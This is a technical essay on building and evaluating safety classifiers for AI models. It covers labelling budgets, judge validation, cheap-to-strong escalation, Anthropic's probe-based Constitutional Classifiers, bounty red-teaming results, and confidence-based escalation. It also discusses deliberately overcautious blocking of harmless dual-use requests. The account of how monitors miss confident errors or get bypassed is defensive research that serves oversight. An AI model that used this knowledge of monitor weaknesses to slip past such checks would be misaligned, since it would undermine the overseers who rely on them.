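To set a classifier's threshold, a developer should label items that score between the thresholds it is considering. Suppose it is deciding whether to lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, and 4,000 exchanges score between the two. If experts label 200 of them and judge 30% harmful, the lower threshold would catch about 1,200 more harmful exchanges and block about 2,800 more harmless ones, give or take about 130. The change is worthwhile if missing a harmful exchange is more than 2.3 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. These labels don't show how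 many harmful exchanges score below 0.25, so a developer who also wants to report recall needs to label a sample from that range.

Neyman allocation is unsuitable for rare severe failures because a group with an expected rate close to zero also has a standard deviation close to zero, so it gets hardly any labels. The relevant quantity is the number of failures that could have gone undetected. If 1,000 random labels include no severe failure, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 300 among the 100,000 exchanges.

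Now suppose severe failures can occur only in 2,000 exchanges about biology, and the developer labels a random 1,000 of them and finds no severe failures. The sample had a one-half chance of missing any given failure. If there were five, it would have missed them all only about 3% of the time, so there are probably no more than four. This works only if the developer is right about where severe failures can occur, so some of the budget should go towards checking that.

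A developer can use one budget both to estimate the overall rate and to check exchanges where failure would be severe. If it reserves 100 of its 1,000 labels for those exchanges and splits the other 900 into 600 for clear cases and 300 for intermediate ones, the standard error of the overall rate rises only from 0.43 to 0.45 points.

### Checking a judge when several answers are defensible

All these methods compare signals with a correct label, but some items don't have one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when a rater considers more than one verdict reasonable but has to choose one. They call a question that allows only one verdict *forced choice*. With a *response set*, the rater instead marks every verdict that could reasonably apply.

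Forcing raters to choose one verdict loses information about which other verdicts they would accept. Suppose ten people rate two replies, and each reply gets five votes for "harmful" and five for "safe". On the first reply, all ten consider both verdicts defensible and pick at random. On the second, five are sure it is harmful and five are sure it is safe. A developer who wants to block any reply that most raters would accept calling harmful should block only the first, but can't tell the two apart from the votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show which verdicts raters consider defensible unless the instructions tell them what to do when several apply.

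Forcing a choice between "safe" and "harmful" can make the wrong judge look best. Suppose people rate both verdicts as defensible on 100 borderline replies, but answer "safe" when they have to pick one. One AI judge also rates both as defensible but picks "harmful", so its measured agreement with people is zero. A second judge rates only "safe" as defensible, and its measured agreement is 100%. A developer who wants to block every reply that is defensibly harmful needs the first judge, because the second would let all 100 through.

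Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as judges. They used each of several agreement measures to select a judge, then checked how well it did its intended job, such as making the same allow-or-block decisions as people. Judges selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, Mistral Small was the best on toxicity but ranked seventh by forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first by that measure, was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

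Nobody had collected response sets from people, which weakens the result. The data contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed that some share of the people who rejected a label such as "toxic" would also have accepted it, and varied that share. They took the range from the AI judges, which had answered every item ten times in each format. On one task, the judges' shares ran from 0.1 to 0.53. When the assumed human share was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of answers, did nearly as well as response sets. Which judge is best therefore depends on an assumption about people, and the 31% is a worst case. The mechanism is still convincing because, when forced to pick one answer, the judges differed widely on items where they would have accepted either.

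The cheapest remedy is to tell raters how to resolve the doubt, using a rule or a clearly defined middle option. Once the owners of the Wi-Fi policy had decided how the two clauses fit together, a single verdict was enough. If the policy doesn't settle the matter, raters can mark every defensible verdict, which takes more effort per item. A developer with a large set of old forced-choice labels doesn't need to replace them all. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct the rest, and judges selected using the corrected labels were almost as good as those selected using full response sets.

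### Removing contested items, or testing on nothing else

Many benchmarks remove items that people can't agree on. Patel and colleagues did this unusually thoroughly for *GIM*, their set of 820 reasoning problems. They spent about 11 hours on each problem, and reviewers checked twice that it had no alternative valid interpretation. The team also rewrote scoring criteria that AI judges were consistently unsure about. This makes sense for a reasoning test, where ambiguity is a flaw in the question, and it partly explains why five judges ranked the tested models almost identically. But models have to handle ambiguous requests safely, so a safety benchmark without them leaves out most of what the model will get wrong.

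The table uses the running example to show how much the choice matters. It gives the error rate a signal would appear to have if the developer sorted the items by disagreement between two signals. The last column is for a third signal that was not used in the sorting, and that is as accurate as the other two and independent of them.

| Test set | Items | Either sorting signal | Third signal |
|---|---|---|---|
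| All exchanges | 100,000 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Contested items removed | 94,018 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Contested items only | 5,982 | 50% | 21% |

Removing the items on which two signals disagree hides about three-quarters of those signals' errors. It also biases comparisons with the third signal in their favor, because it removes every item that only one of the two got wrong.

A test made only of contested items has the opposite bias. When two signals give different yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one is wrong, so their error rates on these items always average 50%. The new signal looks more than twice as accurate only because nobody chose the items for being hard for it. Such a set is useful for finding unclear clauses, as Zhang and colleagues did with conflicts between values, and for choosing between the two signals that produced it, but it isn't a fair test of anything else.

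A developer can avoid both problems by keeping every item and sorting the items by independently rated severity instead of by disagreement. It can then publish separate error rates for clear and intermediate cases, along with the weighted total. It can also keep items that the policy doesn't yet settle, listing and counting them separately until the policy's owners decide them.

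## How to divide checks on live traffic

A live check has to finish while the user waits, whereas evaluation labels can take weeks. Few developers can afford to run their best check on every exchange, so they run a cheap one on everything and escalate some exchanges to a stronger one. The benefit depends mostly on how well the cheap check selects the exchanges to escalate.

### What escalation costs and saves

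Suppose a cheap check costs 1 unit per exchange and has the running example's error rates, 1% on clear cases and 30% on intermediate ones. A strong check costs 20 units. It errs on 10% of intermediate cases and, like the cheap check, on 1% of clear ones. If the developer escalates a share s of the traffic,

cost per exchange = cost of the cheap check + s × cost of the strong check.

Escalating only the 10,000 intermediate cases uses 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units per exchange. That leaves 900 errors on clear cases and 1,000 on intermediate ones, so the error rate falls from 3.9% to 1.9%.

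| Exchanges that get the strong check | Cost per exchange | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,900 |
| A random tenth | 3 | 3,700 |
| All intermediate cases and nothing else | 3 | 1,900 |
| 70% of intermediate cases and 5% of clear ones | 3.3 | 2,500 |
| Everything, with no cheap check | 20 | 1,900 |

Running the strong check on everything costs nearly seven times as much as escalating only the intermediate cases and removes no more errors. If the strong check never erred on clear cases, running it on everything would remove another 900 errors, but at about 1,900 units each, compared with 100 units for each error removed by escalating the intermediate cases.

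The 1.9% error rate is based on the cheap check identifying every intermediate case. If it identifies a more realistic 70%, the error rate is 2.5%. Even that may be optimistic, because that figure is based on the cheap check being wrong about only 30% of the intermediate cases it keeps. If it keeps them because it is confidently wrong about half of them, 3,100 errors remain.

A developer can escalate every exchange that scores above a cut-off on the first check, or only those in a middle band. With a single cut-off, the strong check can overturn false alarms. With a band, the developer blocks the highest-scoring exchanges without a second check. In both designs, harmful exchanges that score too low to be escalated get through. If the first check escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the strong check catches 90% of those, the system catches only 85.5% of harmful exchanges.

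### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a system, whose first version had no escalation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) started from a written *constitution*, a set of rules listing permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permitted explaining school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and replies for each category, and the team translated, paraphrased and disguised them to add variety.

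The team used this material to train two classifiers that ran on all traffic, one for users' prompts and one for the model's replies. The reply classifier scored the text at every token (a word or part of a word), so it could stop a harmful reply partway through.

An early version of the classifier system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

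The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. It was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The improved method refused more, about 1.74% of traffic, when its constitution also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, which are closer to the threshold than most traffic.

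### A probe that decides what to escalate

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers in stages. They began with an *exchange classifier*, which assesses the reply together with the prompt. This made disguised replies easier to recognise but used 50% more compute than the older design.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, about a third of the size and cost, and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, this system costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so escalating less could save at most 23%. To save more, the team needed a cheaper first check.

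The replacement is a linear probe. As the main model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations at each token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to get a harm score. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Each label used to train the probe described a whole exchange. This causes a problem when two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, because ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored highest, so it could score the harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

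In the final system, the probe runs on everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the total is about 0.055 units per exchange, an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the saving that the team reports. For escalated exchanges, the deciding score is a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The scores are logits, which are positive when harm is more likely than not. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, equivalent to a 41% chance of harm. The exchange would pass at a cut-off of 50%. (The cut-off is invented, because Anthropic hasn't published its own.)

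On a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Out of 100,000 exchanges, it would escalate about 5,500 and refuse about 50. More than 99% of the escalated exchanges would pass, so the probe can have a false-alarm rate that would be unacceptable if it blocked exchanges itself.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. Anthropic, however, describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the original system. The 87% comes from comparing it with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper, which were measured under a different policy on different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs themselves, the older one refused 0.073%.

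| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

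The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it, but its cost is far lower.

The last two columns come from *red-teaming*, in which outsiders earn bounties for getting past the safeguards. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system had the lowest rate per query, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the oldest design's rate, testers would have uncovered an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties and some of the questions also changed between rounds.

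In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. That is encouraging, but a bounty programme can miss such attacks. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find some that worked on the previous system.

### Why the probe and the classifier work better together

As with a panel of judges, averaging two scores helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose harmful exchanges score, on average, two standard deviations above the threshold on each signal. One signal alone misses 2.3% of them. Averaging it with a second signal lowers this to 2.0% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to 0.7% if the correlation is 0.3. A second signal with unrelated errors can therefore help more than a slightly more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the first.

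Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the larger classifier with the probe stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller classifier, even though the probe uses almost no extra compute. The team chose the weights for combining scores using the test data, which inflates the result slightly, but equal weights did nearly as well.

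The correlation was between scores, so it doesn't directly measure shared mistakes. The probe and the classifiers were also trained on much of the same material, and may miss some of the same cases as a result.

### Escalating a middle band instead

Neither of Anthropic's papers plots disagreement between signals against severity, so they don't show whether the escalated 5.5% are mostly intermediate cases. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, which suggests that many of the 5.5% are clear cases that merely mention sensitive subjects.

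The probe also escalates every exchange that scores above a threshold, including those that are plainly harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that uses a probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low and sends only the rest, about 8% of cases, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

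When harm is rare, the choice between these designs has little effect on how many exchanges are escalated. Anthropic's system refuses 0.05% of traffic and escalates 5.5%. If it refused the same exchanges on the probe's score alone, it would escalate about 1% fewer and could no longer overturn the probe's false alarms. Escalating only a middle band of scores reduces escalations more on a test set where half the items are harmful.

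A developer can also define the band as the cases where two verdicts that take little compute disagree, for example by escalating whatever Qwen3Guard passes in loose mode but flags in strict mode. This works only if the classifier's uncertain cases are the ones it gets wrong.

### Blocking dual-use requests on purpose

*Constitutional Classifiers++* leaves it to future work to create training examples that teach a classifier exactly where the boundary lies. In the meantime, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests near that boundary, according to its later reports on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026.

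Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A blocked request goes to a less capable model, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than an outright refusal would. After researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

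Outside testers noticed the margin in their benchmark results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed roughly 8% of the tasks in one general index, mostly science questions, to the weaker model. Another tester recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Such questions make up a much larger share of benchmarks than of ordinary traffic, so these figures are consistent with a low overall refusal rate.

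In a more detailed account, published in July, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- *prohibited use*, such as building ransomware, which it aims to block entirely
- *high-risk dual use*, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, which it also expects to block until it can verify users better
- *low-risk dual use*, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, where it allows many requests but still blocks "a large fraction"
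- *benign use*, such as debugging, which it doesn't intend to block

Anthropic says legitimate and harmful requests in high-risk dual-use areas differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. A stronger classifier can't supply that information. If half the people who send a request are authorized and half are criminals, any check based only on the text will be wrong half the time, whether it costs 1 unit or 20. In the terms used earlier, missing context causes these disputes, and the remedy is to add it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users.

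Other false alarms come from a badly drawn boundary, which better training data can fix. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later rewrote the constitution to detail harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

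If the traffic was the same, at least 85% of the requests that the old classifier blocked must therefore pass the new one. Most are probably everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, since Anthropic still blocks dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the company publishes no miss rate, so we can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better-placed boundary and how much from a more lenient one.

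According to Anthropic's system card, the next version, Fable 5.1, has a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable. Its safeguards still produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

### Escalating when a judge isn't confident

An AI judge can also decide what to escalate by how confident it is in its own verdict. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method with a mathematical guarantee. A cheap judge compares two answers and estimates its confidence. If the confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The guarantee is that

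P(verdict matches the human majority, given that a judge was confident enough) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the disagreement rate that the developer will accept.

To set the confidence threshold, the developer needs a *calibration set*, a random sample of items that people have labelled. The developer starts with a very high threshold, counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it, and uses that count to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The developer then lowers the threshold in steps, recalculating the bound each time, and stops before the bound exceeds α.

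For example, suppose α is 10% and the developer accepts a 10% chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad threshold. With 200 items above the threshold, the judge can disagree with people on at most 14 (7%). With 50 items, it can disagree on at most one. With fewer than 22, even agreement on every item isn't enough.

Jung and colleagues tested the method with three judges from that period, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo. On a set of chat answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every answer. With a target of 85% agreement, the full system gave verdicts on 63% of the items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo produced only 17.5% of those verdicts.

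For those results, each judge answered five times, with different examples of people's preferences in the prompt, and its confidence was the average probability it gave to its preferred answer. This made the system cost 2.8 times as much as getting one GPT-4-turbo verdict on every item. With a single run per judge, the system cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo alone and still gave verdicts on 61% of the items.

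Raters also disagreed more on items where the system gave no verdict. On average, 82% of raters chose the majority answer for those items, compared with 90% for the rest. So the method tended to pick out contested items, though only roughly.

The guarantee is weaker for live safety checks than it sounds:

- It assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. The method still worked when the answers came from different AI models, but attackers deliberately look for inputs unlike those the developer has tested.
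- It covers the average item. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 99% of the time. A developer would need a separate guarantee for harmful exchanges.
- Declining to give a verdict isn't an option in live use. Someone or something has to decide whether the user gets a reply.

### How overconfidence defeats escalation

Suppose the cheap check in the running example reports 99% confidence on clear cases and 95% on intermediate ones, though it is right about only 70% of the intermediate ones. A developer who escalates everything below 90% confidence will escalate nothing, and the error rate will stay at 3.9%. Raising the cut-off to 97% fixes this, because confidence is still lower on the intermediate cases. But if the check reports 99% on both groups, no cut-off can separate them.

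The check can therefore have two faults. It is badly *calibrated* if its confidence doesn't match how often it is right, and it *ranks* errors badly if it is at least as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. A new cut-off can correct for bad calibration but not for bad ranking.

Jung and colleagues' tests showed both faults. When they took GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value and kept only verdicts with confidence above 85%, the system met the 85% target in only 0.1% of the splits. On another set of chat answers, Mistral-7B's confidence distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

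*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures both properties for content moderation. It combines about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful, and asks each model whether to flag each item. Six general-purpose open models averaged 94% confidence but were right only 74% of the time.

Temperature scaling, described earlier for training on contested items, cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B needed a temperature of 9, which turns a confidence of 99% into 62%. But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the items, so it can't improve the choice of which to send to a person first.

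The last two columns of the table, calculated from Hu's figures, show the share of each model's errors that reviewers would find if they checked its least confident verdicts. If they checked the same number of verdicts at random, they would find 20% and 50% of the errors.

| Model | Calibration error | Overall error rate | Errors in the least confident fifth | Errors in the least confident half |
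|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 57% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 20.5% | 47% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 42% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 25.5% | 34% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 28% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 46.4% | 25% | 64% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B have almost the same calibration error, but reviewing a fifth of the verdicts would find 57% of Qwen's errors and only 28% of OLMo's. A developer who chose a first check by calibration error alone could easily pick the wrong model.

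How a developer measures a model's confidence also matters. When Hu asked the six models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, the ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities behind their verdicts, but for all six models they were worse at separating wrong verdicts from right ones. The probabilities, where they are available, are therefore the better choice for deciding which verdicts to escalate, with a cut-off set on labelled data.

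Half of these items are harmful, so the percentages won't carry over to live traffic. A fifth of live traffic would also be far too much for people to review. The models are small and fairly old. A developer can run the same test on its own cheap check by labelling a random sample of traffic, sorting it by the check's confidence, and counting how many errors fall in the share it can escalate.

Confident errors will still get through, so escalating a small random share of the remaining traffic is also worthwhile. In the running example, sending 1% of the 90,000 clear cases to the strong check would raise the cost per exchange only from 3 units to 3.18. If the two checks' errors are independent, those 900 exchanges would contain about nine of the cheap check's mistakes, and the strong check would catch nearly all of them.
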